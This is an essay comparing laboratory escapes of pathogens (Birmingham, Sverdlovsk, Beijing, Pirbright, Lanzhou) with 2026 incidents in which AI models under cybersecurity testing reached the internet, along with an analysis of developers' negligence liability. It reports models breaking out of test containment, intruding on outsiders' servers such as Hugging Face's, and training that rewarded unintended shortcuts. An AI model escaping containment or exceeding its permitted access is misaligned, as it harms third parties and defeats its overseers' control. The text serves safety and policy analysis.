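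The British institute had no product to sell, and it left the internet connected to make its test realistic. Researchers planning a Zika trial faced a similar choice. The panel ruled out infecting volunteers through sex, although that was one of the routes that mattered most, and accepted that an injection would make the results somewhat less realistic. A public testing body could also accept less realism and give its agents a copy of part of the internet. Had the institute done so, it would have learned a little less about what a real attacker could do, but the open-source maintainer would not have had to fend off an experiment he didn't know he was in.

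## What escapes from biological laboratories show

Laboratories that study dangerous microbes have accidentally harmed outsiders many times. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, list 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024; 56 of them led to infections in the wider community and 29 led to deaths. Five well-known escapes are worth close study because outside investigators have examined what went wrong, whom it hurt and what happened to the people in charge.

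### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

Janet Parker was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham. Her studio was on the floor above a laboratory that studied smallpox, but she had nothing to do with its research. She fell ill on 11 August 1978, ten months after the world's last known natural case of smallpox. A doctor took her rash for a reaction to an antibiotic. Nearly two weeks passed before a hospital suspected smallpox and sent samples to the regional diagnostic laboratory, which was the one below her studio. Its head, Henry Bedson, examined them and found the virus. Parker died on 11 September. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered.

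The government appointed a team led by Professor R. A. Shooter to investigate. Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, considered whether the virus had travelled through the air, on a person or on contaminated equipment, but reached no definite conclusion. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the university. The magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons, and the university took the dismissal as proof that it was not at fault. Parker's husband received £25,000 in 1981, after her trade union brought a claim.

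There had been earlier accidents. In 1966 a smallpox outbreak affected 73 people in the West Midlands, and the first of them was probably another photographer in Parker's department. In 1973 an infection from a London laboratory killed two people, and a public inquiry recommended better precautions.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax, a bacterial disease that humans usually catch from animals. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. Independent scientists could not investigate in the city until 1992.

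Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from a military microbiology facility on Monday 2 April. They used gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a government list of the dead to identify 66 people who died and 11 who survived. In 1988, Soviet doctors had reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. Most of the victims the team mapped had spent their days within a strip about four kilometres long, running from the facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind blew that way for most of 2 April and rarely did so again that month. The amount of anthrax in the air was probably less than a gram and may have been as little as a few milligrams.

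Meselson and his co-authors left open what caused the release. Dhawan and colleagues give what is now the usual explanation. Workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours.

Secrecy probably increased the number of deaths. Among the people who died, symptoms most often began nine or ten days after the release, and in one case 43 days after, so officers at the facility could have warned many of them while they were still healthy. Medical teams gave antibiotics to the households of people who were already ill. That made sense if a family had shared bad meat, but it missed many of the people who had been downwind. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that the military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with. The Russian government eventually compensated the families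 of the dead under a 1992 law.

### SARS in Beijing, 2004

The SARS coronavirus killed 193 people in Beijing in the 2003 epidemic. After the epidemic ended, the virus infected people in several laboratories that were studying it. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, describe one infection in Singapore in September 2003, after an improper procedure, and another in Taiwan that December, probably from a contaminated chamber. Neither person infected anyone else.

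The next escape, from the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, did reach outsiders. Researchers there treated live SARS virus in a high-containment laboratory to inactivate it, then used it in an ordinary laboratory without testing whether the treatment had worked. A postgraduate student who was studying a different virus in the ordinary laboratory fell ill on 25 March 2004. Her mother came to nurse her, caught SARS and died. A hospital nurse who looked after the student also fell ill, and infected her own parents, her aunt and two patients who shared her room. A second researcher from the institute became ill in April. Only two of the nine patients China reported worked at the institute, according to the *SARS Update* (2004) of the CDC, the main US public health agency.

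Doctors treated the nurse for pneumonia and then suspected tuberculosis. Her test for SARS came back positive on 21 April, almost four weeks after the student's first symptoms. Two other laboratory workers had SARS-like illnesses in February and later proved to have antibodies to the virus, so the problem could have been caught sooner. Once doctors recognised the disease, the authorities quarantined 747 people in Beijing and 115 in Anhui, the student's home province, and the outbreak ended within a month. The World Health Organization thought the badly inactivated virus was the most likely source but could not fully exclude other explanations (*Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons for Global Public*, Infection Control Today). Jia reported for SciDev.Net that officials lost their posts over the outbreak.

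### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, 2007

Foot-and-mouth disease is harmless to people, but it spreads so fast among cattle, sheep and pigs that a country with an outbreak loses most of its livestock exports. In 2007 only two British laboratories had permission to handle the live virus, and they shared a site at Pirbright in Surrey. One was the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health, and the other belonged to Merial, a company that made vaccines. Waste from both ran into a single treatment plant, which the institute managed.

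Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, found the weak point in the drains and no serious fault in the high-containment laboratories themselves. The institute worked with small amounts of virus, but Merial grew 12,000 litres of it around the time the first cattle became infected. Merial disinfected its waste before discharging it, but some virus probably survived, so the pipes to the treatment plant needed to be watertight. They were old and almost certainly leaked. Spratt thought it most likely that virus from Merial had reached the soil this way and that contractors' vehicles had carried it to a farm, though he stressed that this was unproven and might remain so.

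A farmer noticed a sick animal on 29 July and reported it on 2 August. Tests confirmed foot and mouth disease the next day, and a day later scientists identified a strain that nobody in Britain was known to hold outside Pirbright. The government declared the outbreak over on 8 September, but within four days it announced another infected farm. Eight farms were infected in all. Anderson (2008), in *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, reports that 2,160 animals were slaughtered, and gives estimated costs of £47 million to the environment department, Defra, and £100 million to the livestock industry. Much of the industry's loss must have fallen on farmers whose animals never caught the disease but could not be moved or exported. Some of these farmers later sued. The government offered farmers in England £12.5 million in support.

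People at Pirbright had worried about the pipes for years. The institute, Merial and Defra discussed replacing them, but nobody provided the money. Defra was badly placed to insist, because it licensed the site and was also the institute's biggest customer. The *Sixth Report* of the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee cites a finding that Defra assigned less than half of one vet's time to regulating all the British laboratories in the top category for animal diseases. The vet knew that live virus was probably entering the drains, but trusted the final treatment plant to kill it. Defra's senior managers didn't know about the weaknesses. In Anderson's words, no one took a "whole picture" approach to the risks.

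Nobody was penalized for the outbreak. Farmers Weekly's *No prosecutions over foot-and-mouth outbreak* reported that Surrey County Council had considered prosecuting but could not prove which laboratory was responsible. The maximum fine would have been only £5,000. Genetic tests could not identify the source because the outbreak virus was almost equally close to both laboratories' stocks, differing from Merial's at five positions and from the institute's at six. The shared drains probably caused the leak, and they also made it impossible to hold either laboratory responsible.

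In November, two weeks after Merial received permission to restart production, live virus again entered the drains through a faulty valve. Merial had not told the institute that it had restarted work. The virus went no further this time because the government had required repairs to the drains as a condition of the new licence.

### Brucellosis in Lanzhou, 2019

The Lanzhou escape infected far more people than the other four. A state-owned factory in the Chinese city made a vaccine against brucellosis, a livestock disease that rarely kills people but can cause fever, joint pain and exhaustion for months or years. In July and August 2019 the factory used expired disinfectant, so live bacteria drifted in its exhaust over the surrounding district.

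The leak came to light at a neighbouring veterinary institute, where two students tested positive on 28 November. According to *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis*, 181 of 671 staff and students there had antibodies by 25 December, though only one had symptoms. Caixin reported in *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020) that the company at first covered up the leak. When the authorities disclosed it on 26 December, they said about 200 people had antibodies and assured residents that the bacteria would not harm them.

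The number of people who tested positive for brucellosis rose as testing widened. In September 2020, just after Caixin had published an investigation, China's National Health Commission (2020) gave a figure of 3,245 among almost 22,000 people tested. By early November it was 6,620 out of 55,725, according to Global Times' *Eight people punished for Lanzhou brucellosis incident that so far infects 6,620* (2020). At the end of that month it reached 10,528 out of 68,571, according to *Brucellosis Outbreak in China, 2019*. Many of these people may never have felt ill, but Caixin reported that thousands of patients went months without a diagnosis and missed the period when treatment works best.

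The factory's owner promised 80 million yuan ($12.2 million) in compensation and lifelong health care for affected residents. By the end of November 2020, 3,244 people had signed compensation agreements averaging 7,450 yuan (about $1,100), and some complained that it was too little. Eight executives received warnings or other discipline, and some lost their posts, according to Sixth Tone's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Patients to Receive Payouts From Factory*.

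### What the five escapes have in common

Apart from Birmingham, where the route is unknown, the likely causes were mundane: a missing filter, a leaking pipe, an out-of-date chemical and an inactivation method that nobody had checked. In all four cases the microbe seems to have escaped in something that the staff were discharging or believed they had made safe. The sealed rooms, which had received most of the money and attention, apparently worked.

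Several escapes also followed warnings. Parker's department had probably seen a smallpox infection before, workers at Sverdlovsk had complained about clogged filters, and Pirbright's managers knew that their pipes were old. Such warnings are easy to pick out afterwards, and plenty of laboratories with old pipes have never caused an outbreak. Even so, the Pirbright warning concerned the part that failed, and replacing the pipes would have cost far less than £147 million.

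In all five cases the public learned of the escape because somebody outside the laboratory fell ill or tested positive. This made detection slow, since the doctors who saw the first patients had little reason to suspect a rare laboratory microbe. Official denial then added months of delay in Lanzhou and more than a decade in Sverdlovsk. Dhawan and colleagues found that late disclosure and misinformation recurred in the seven outbreaks they studied in depth, but they had chosen outbreaks with plenty of published evidence, which may not be typical. Officials don't always respond with denial, and the British government commissioned two independent reviews of Pirbright the day after the first case.

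Victims had little success in holding anyone accountable for the harm. One prosecution failed and another never began. In both cases, investigators couldn't establish exactly how the microbe had escaped. The Lanzhou leak was the only one where the organisation responsible agreed to pay its victims as a group, and it raised its offer only after the press exposed the scale of the outbreak.

### Why the cases give no escape rate

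These cases cannot show how often laboratories leak, because nobody has a full count of escapes or of laboratories and the years they operated. The list of 70 leaks also probably overstates how often a leak does harm, because an escape that makes nobody ill is easy to miss and embarrassing to report.

One of the few published estimates comes from Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two American public health researchers, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They calculated it in two steps:

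1. US laboratories working with certain dangerous agents at the second-highest level of containment had reported four infections of staff in at most 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year.
2. Models of how a new, easily transmitted strain of influenza would spread gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak.

Multiplying the two figures gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year that a laboratory working on such a strain would cause a pandemic. The first figure is based on only four infections, and the second comes from simulations of one kind of virus. The result is a reasonable argument for caution about that research, but it provides little evidence about the risk from a vaccine factory with faulty drains, and none about the risk from AI.

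AI developers should be able to produce better figures than biologists can. Software can record every test run, so Anthropic could search its past evaluations and count the intrusions. No laboratory has a comparable record of every time somebody opened a flask. But the accuracy of such a count depends on the search, which developers have so far mostly done themselves.

### Biosafety levels

Biologists match their precautions to the biological agent they handle. In the United States, the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) describe four biosafety levels in a shared manual.

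| Level | Typical agents | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary hygiene on an open bench |
| 2 | Agents of moderate danger, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Air that flows inward, two sets of self-closing doors, and cabinets for all work with the agent |
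| 4 | Agents that threaten life and often have no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply or sealed cabinets, in an isolated area that decontaminates its waste and exhaust |

Britain uses a similar scale. The level also depends on what the researchers intend to do, since growing a microbe in bulk is riskier than testing a single sample. At Pirbright, Merial's modern plant was probably a greater danger than the institute's shabby laboratories, because it handled much more virus.

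A hazard scale designed mainly with staff in mind can leave out the risks to outsiders. Britain put foot-and-mouth virus in its top category for animal diseases but in its lowest for human diseases, because it doesn't make laboratory workers ill. The Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee supported a plan to combine the different sets of rules. It also thought that laboratories should need permission before starting work at the two highest levels, and that any shared site should have one clearly identified "controlling mind" responsible for its risks.

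### Committees with members from outside

Research institutions in the United States also have biosafety committees. NIH requires them under guidelines it first issued in 1976 for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. A committee must have at least five members, including at least two who have no other connection with the institution and whose job is to represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment.

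Biosafety committees deal with one of Daniel Hausman's objections to relying on ethics review boards, which never see dangerous research that has no human subjects. A biosafety committee reviews an experiment because of what the organism might do, even if the experiment has no human subjects. But the NIH guidelines bind only institutions that receive NIH support for this kind of research, though some companies follow them voluntarily. The institution also selects the committee's outside members. And a committee that reviews research proposals would probably not have noticed the expired disinfectant in Lanzhou, which was a matter for routine inspection.

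Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave its residents a larger role. In 1976 Harvard University planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments at the second-highest level of containment. Scientists disagreed about the danger, some Harvard professors objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. That July the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, which it later extended. It also set up a review board of local people, none of whom worked in recombinant DNA research. The members included a structural engineer, a physician, a nun and a businessman who sold heating oil.

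The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony and discussion, and reported in January 1977. It recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with additions, including better training, monitoring for escaped organisms and a community representative on each institution's biosafety committee. It also held that the pursuit of knowledge can't justify exposing the public to risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept that risk. In February the council turned the recommendations into law, which covered companies as well as universities. The NIH rules bound only institutions that took NIH funding.

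The Cambridge review was the kind of decision Hausman wanted, one made by representatives of the people at risk. It delayed the work by about half a year and did no obvious lasting damage to research, since the city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. A similar review would be harder to arrange for AI, because a city council can represent the people who live near a laboratory but no elected body represents everyone with a networked computer.

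### US policy on dangerous pathogens in 2026

US policy in 2026 starts from an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. The order stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (broadly, experiments that could make a disease agent more harmful or more transmissible) until a new policy was in place. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the previous administration's 2024 oversight policy. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy, so scientists knew that the government wanted tighter control but not exactly which experiments it would allow.

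The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which has long been a gap in oversight. The US oversees risky biology mostly through conditions on grants. The main exception is the select agent programme, which requires anyone who wants to hold listed pathogens or toxins to register with the government, whoever funds the work. A system based on grants would also miss most AI experiments. Something like the select agent programme would cover them, but would need a list of known dangers.

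### How far the comparison with AI holds

Developers have so far had a large advantage over biologists because they could shut down their agents, whereas nobody can recall a virus that copies itself in each new host. The agents in the 2026 incidents relied on models running on computers that the developers or their partners controlled, so stopping the test stopped the agents. Some effects, such as data theft or the release of a harmful software package, could outlast the test. Developers would lose much of this advantage if an agent copied its own model to outside machines.

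Biologists have an advantage over AI developers because they know whom to protect. Foot-and-mouth virus infects hoofed animals, so the Pirbright laboratories could forbid their staff to go near farms, and the government could stop the movement of livestock once the virus had escaped. The Beijing authorities traced everyone who had been close to a patient. An AI agent has no fixed hosts or incubation period, and it can attack a machine on another continent as easily as one nearby. Its victims may also see no sign of an attack, as in some of the 2026 incidents, so waiting for outsiders to report a problem would work even less well for AI than it did for disease.

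A model may act towards a goal, and for containment this is its most important difference from a virus. Suppose a laboratory has three barriers, each of which fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together on only one day in a million. This calculation is a sensible starting point for a virus, which doesn't look for a leaking pipe, although shared drains can make barriers fail together. It is much less reassuring for a model that is trying to get out, because the model can keep testing the barriers until it finds a weak one and then use what it has learned on the next. OpenAI's models broke through containment in July. Most of the other incidents were more like Pirbright, in that somebody had left a way out and the model went through it.

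AI models and test set-ups are easy to copy, so mistakes spread. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model in the same faulty set-up within days, and a testing firm can supply that set-up to several developers, as Irregular did. A biological laboratory rarely repeats a mistake so quickly. Copying also helps developers, who can rehearse a test with a weaker model and look for open connections before using a stronger one.

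Biosafety levels are hard to apply to AI because assigning one requires knowing roughly what a biological agent can do, and capability evaluations are run to find that out about a model. Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when nobody knew whether recombinant organisms would be dangerous. They began with strict rules, relaxed them as evidence accumulated, and used weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Starting with strict rules and relaxing them later could also work for AI, and graded precautions for AI tests follow the same logic. Using a weakened model mostly would not work, since testers would learn little about what the full model can do.

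The lessons that still apply despite these differences are mostly about people and organisations. Beijing's researchers assumed that their virus was dead, and Anthropic's testers assumed that their environments had no internet access. In both cases, somebody needed to check the assumption first. Pirbright's shared drains resemble the arrangement between developers and Irregular, in which a misunderstanding between two organisations left a path open. One named party should be responsible for the whole route from the experiment to the outside world, and its inspector should not also be a customer of the organisation being inspected, as Defra was at Pirbright. These checks matter more when an experiment involves an agent that looks for weaknesses, because it is more likely than a microbe to find any they miss.

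Such measures won't stop every escape, and a capable model may get past barriers that would contain any virus. But the second leak at Pirbright suggests that they are worth having. Although the valve failed and the two laboratories were still communicating poorly, the repaired drains kept the virus on the site.

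## When a developer owes a duty of reasonable care

Some farmers sued over money they lost after the 2007 Pirbright escape, although their own animals had never caught the disease. In 2009 an English judge dismissed their claims in *D Pride and Partners v Institute for Animal Health* without deciding whether anybody had been careless. They lost because negligence law doesn't compensate every kind of loss, and many outsiders harmed by an AI test would have the same problem.

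A claim in negligence has four elements, and the claimant has to establish all of them:

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. **Breach.** The defendant did not take reasonable care.
3. **Causation.** The lack of care caused the claimant's harm.
4. **Damage.** The harm is of a kind that courts compensate in negligence.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based in California, so California law matters most here. Courts have had little chance to apply it to companies that train general-purpose models, and most of the early lawsuits concern what chatbots said to their users.

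### Whether a developer owes outsiders anything

Under section 7(a) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American accident law that judges often follow, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm "ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care". Section 7(b) lets a court make an exception for a whole class of cases if it has a good reason of principle or policy. The duty doesn't depend on a contract or a sale. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. They describe a hypothetical test in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes and damages machines around the world, and they think the company could plausibly be liable.

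California also presumes a duty, and its courts use a list of factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) to decide whether to make an exception. James Rowland was a guest in Nancy Christian's flat when a cracked tap handle broke and cut his hand. She had known about the crack and hadn't warned him. The state's supreme court let him sue, and listed what could justify departing from the general duty:

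- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it is that the claimant suffered it
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to it
- how much moral blame the conduct deserves
- how far a duty would help to prevent future harm
- what burden a duty would put on the defendant, and its consequences for the community
- whether insurance is available, and at what cost

The same court applied these factors in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023) and ruled against a bystander. Robert Kuciemba worked on a building site in San Francisco. He and his wife, Corby, alleged that in 2020 his employer broke a health order by moving in workers from a site where they might have been exposed to the coronavirus. He fell ill and infected her, and she needed a respirator. The court accepted that an employer could easily foresee this kind of infection, but held that employers owe workers' households no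 duty to prevent it. It reasoned that such a duty would have exposed almost every employer in the state to claims. No employer could have been certain of keeping out so contagious a virus, the source of an infection would have been hard to prove, and frightened employers might have cut back essential services. In 2016 the court had reached the opposite result for households exposed to asbestos on workers' clothes, where far fewer businesses were involved.

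An outsider harmed by an AI test would have stronger arguments than Corby Kuciemba on most of these points. Only a few companies run such tests, their logs can usually show which model entered which machine, and some useful precautions are cheap. Developers could reply that almost anyone with a networked computer might sue, and that a duty would discourage tests that protect the public. But a developer can meet the duty by taking reasonable care, so these seem better arguments for a lenient standard than for no duty. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died, a California court would probably find that the developer owed the patient a duty.

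### Losses that negligence law usually leaves out

As far as anyone knows, the 2026 incidents did not physically injure anyone. Their victims lost data, staff time and money. Section 7 covers physical harm, which means injury to people or damage to land and tangible things. A financial loss that doesn't follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property is a pure economic loss. Courts rarely compensate such losses in negligence because they worry that one accident can cause a chain of financial losses with no obvious end.

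*Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966) arose from an earlier outbreak near Pirbright. The government closed local cattle markets, and a firm of auctioneers lost its commissions. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the institute had carelessly let the virus escape. The judge accepted that the institute could owe a duty to people whose cattle might catch the disease, but held that it owed none to the auctioneers, who owned nothing that the virus could damage. The farmers in the *Pride* case did own livestock, but their animals were healthy, and they lost money because of restrictions on moving them. Their claim also failed, even though anyone could have foreseen that an outbreak would bring restrictions.

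California's supreme court followed similar reasoning in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas storage site near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months, thousands of residents moved out, and businesses within five miles lost customers. The court held that the gas company owed those businesses no duty to protect them from purely financial loss. It found no principled way to decide which businesses could recover such losses, whether by distance from the leak or by type of business. It kept an exception for special relationships, as when a builder renovating a restaurant knows that delay will hurt the tenant's business.

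The worry about endless claims hardly applies when an agent has entered an organisation's own computers. Hugging Face is more like the farmer with sick cattle than the auctioneer, because the agents acted on its own servers. But a break-in may leave those servers physically unharmed, so the usual rule can defeat a claim even though the reasons for the rule don't justify doing so.

Clean-up costs are probably the largest loss for most victims. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, and the company had spent time trying to block them. California's supreme court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. The claim was for interference with property, not negligence, but a developer would still cite the case. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),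 Ketan Ramakrishnan describes a similar case in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database and destroys nothing, but the company has to spend heavily on understanding the threat. He concludes that the company has no remedy under current accident law.

Hugging Face has a somewhat better case because it had to rebuild machines it could no longer trust. It could argue that a server nobody can safely use is damaged. American courts have disagreed about a similar question in insurance disputes. A federal court in Arizona decided in 2000 that losing data and functions counted as physical damage, while an appeals court held in 2003 that data is not tangible property.

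The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not seem to fill the gap. It lets victims of hacking sue, and it expressly counts the costs of investigating a break-in and restoring systems as losses. But it is aimed at people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and it rules out claims for negligent software design. The developers in 2026 didn't intend their models to enter anyone else's system.

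Stolen data is a difficult case because the owner usually still has the data but has lost its secrecy, and the value of that secrecy depends on who saw the data. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of lasting harm or of the theft or exposure of sensitive information, though one of its models had reached a database of live records. If that is right, the damages would be small. American courts disagree about whether people whose personal details leak can sue over the risk of future misuse alone.

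Claims for **lost business** are the weakest. A company that couldn't work because Hugging Face was unavailable would be in the same position as the auctioneers. Hugging Face could recover lost sales more easily if they resulted from damage to its own property, so the argument that unusable servers count as damaged property is worth more to it than the price of the servers.

### Working out how much care is reasonable

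An outsider with a recoverable loss must also show that the developer took too little care. The best-known approach to this question comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), where a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with nobody on board. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more exact to compare the burden of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents.

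Anthropic's first review of its tests provides numbers for a rough example:

1. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.
2. At that rate, 100,000 further runs would produce about 4.3 escapes.
3. Suppose each escape costs outsiders $2 million, an invented figure. The expected loss is then about $8.5 million.
4. Suppose also that monitoring all the runs costs $1 million and prevents 80% of the loss. It saves outsiders about $6.8 million, so reasonable care requires it.
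5. About $1.7 million of expected loss remains. A further measure that costs $1.5 million and halves this would save only $850,000, so reasonable care doesn't require it.

The rate in the first step is uncertain because the six runs made up only three incidents, and four of the runs hit the same victim. Counting incidents rather than runs gives a rate of about 2.1 per 100,000 runs and an expected loss of $4.3 million. Monitoring would then save $3.4 million, still well above its cost. It would be worthwhile unless the average incident cost outsiders less than about $590,000. Some of the real incidents probably cost much less than that, but the average has to include a small chance of a far worse one.

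Runs are also not independent. A faulty set-up can expose thousands of runs at once, so escapes tend to come in clusters. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of escapes if the rate is correct, but it makes the rate much harder to estimate from three incidents.

The count was also incomplete, because the first search missed the set of records that contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this case, which occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a low but meaningless rate, because many of those records had nothing to do with cybersecurity tests.

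All four incidents happened in environments that the same partner had built and that had internet access by mistake. A claimant might therefore do better to argue that someone should have checked the connection than to argue about monitoring. That check would have cost far less than $1 million and prevented nearly all the harm, so the claimant would win on almost any plausible figures. The formula is more useful for a case like OpenAI's, where the missing precautions were expensive and might not have worked.

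Juries don't usually do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction asks them how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Most people would probably give some weight to cost, but they might not be impressed by a company that had calculated the cost of breaking into strangers' computers and decided to accept it.

### Earlier warnings

How much care is reasonable depends on what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. OpenAI is in the harder position because its staff had seen several warning signs since late May. Axios adds that OpenAI's training may have encouraged the behaviour. Some training runs rewarded models that got results by methods their trainers had not intended. A claimant could argue that OpenAI had reinforced dangerous behaviour and then tested the models without enough protection against it.

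OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about some of these signs. This is a weak legal defence because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. A better defence is that warnings look clearer in hindsight. Security teams receive many false alarms, and a court should judge the decision to resume testing on 7 July by how a careful company would have interpreted the evidence that day. But OpenAI had found a real break-out two days earlier, which was a much more specific warning than a general fear that models might misbehave.

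Anthropic doesn't seem to have known of any earlier escape by its own models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". It also names two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which it says the company had described in earlier reports. Anthropic therefore knew roughly what a model might do if it reached the internet, and its mistake was to believe that the model couldn't reach it. A claimant's lawyer would quote the phrase about operational security, though it isn't an admission of legal fault. The lawyer could make less use of Anthropic's decision to suspend tests that might reach the internet, because American courts generally don't accept later safety measures as proof of earlier carelessness.

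Victims of later incidents will find these arguments easier to make. Since July 2026, no large developer can plausibly say it had never heard of a test reaching outsiders.

### Removed safeguards and industry custom

A developer can switch off a model's safeguards for a test without being negligent, since the test may be worthless with them on. But its other precautions must then be stricter, just as an engineer who takes the guard off a machine to examine it should first make sure that nobody is standing nearby.

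Anthropic calls running without these safeguards "standard for cybersecurity evaluations", which amounts to an appeal to industry custom. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but following them is a less reliable defence.

The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also by Learned Hand. Two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the American east coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

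Custom is even weaker evidence of reasonable care in AI testing. The industry has few companies, several of them used the same testing firm, and their practices are only a few years old. If they all trusted the same supplier's settings, that is better evidence of how a mistake spread than that trusting the settings was reasonable. Custom could still help outsiders in the future, because once most developers check connections before each test, a developer that doesn't will find it hard to justify skipping the check.

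### When another firm builds the test

American law usually doesn't hold a company liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. But the company is still liable for its own carelessness in choosing, instructing or supervising the contractor, and courts don't let it hand over certain duties.

Anthropic would have trouble putting all the blame for the open connection on Irregular. It described the cause as a misunderstanding, which normally involves two parties, and it supplied the dangerous part, a model without safeguards. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture". That is narrower than taking full responsibility, which is what Xinhua reported. The phrase describes how engineers learn from failures and doesn't settle who should pay. A court could find both companies liable.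 It would want to know what each had told the other about the internet connection, and whether either had tested it.

Ramakrishnan sees a compelling case for holding commercial testing firms liable, but suggests that they might be liable only for gross negligence or recklessness, and that nonprofit testers should perhaps have complete immunity. This would protect a small but useful industry from ruinous claims. But a firm that serves several developers can repeat one mistake across all of them, so ordinary care by testing firms does the most good. If they are held to a lower standard, developers should have to check their work.

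A victim's own carelessness can also affect a claim. Irregular says that several common security practices were missing from the website its customers' models attacked. In California, such lapses would reduce the owner's damages in proportion to the owner's share of the fault, but would not defeat the claim.

### Proving that the carelessness caused the harm

A claimant who shows that a developer was careless and that its model did damage must also show that the harm would probably not have happened if the developer had taken the precaution it left out. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that this requirement will often defeat claims about AI. If a developer skipped some safety testing, nobody may be able to tell whether more testing would have revealed the fault, because nobody fully understands how the model works.

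Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

Causation is easier to prove for most internal tests. If a model reached a website over a connection that should have been closed, closing it would have prevented the harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both said that the protections around their released products would have made such attacks far less likely, and those statements are evidence against them. Causation is harder to prove when a model breaks out through an unknown flaw, because the developer can argue that a capable enough model would have found another way out.

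A California law passed in 2025 bars defendants, including developers, from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. The claimant still needs evidence, and the developer holds nearly all of it. The dispute over the Australian Medicare portal shows how little an outsider can establish without the logs.

### Why product liability rarely fits

People injured by a defective product can sometimes recover damages from its maker without proving carelessness, even if they never bought it. But Ramakrishnan points out that product liability applies only to products that somebody has sold or distributed. A developer that tests a model in-house has done neither. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the copy that took part was running with reduced safeguards in OpenAI's own test, which involved no customers.

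American courts also haven't settled whether software is a product, though a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in 2025. Even if they agree that it is, the concept of a defect fits these tests badly. In California, a jury may have to weigh the benefits of a product's design against its risks and consider whether a safer design was feasible. If a test of whether a research model can break into computers harms an outsider, the fault lies in how the developer ran the test, because a model that is good at breaking in is not badly designed for that purpose.

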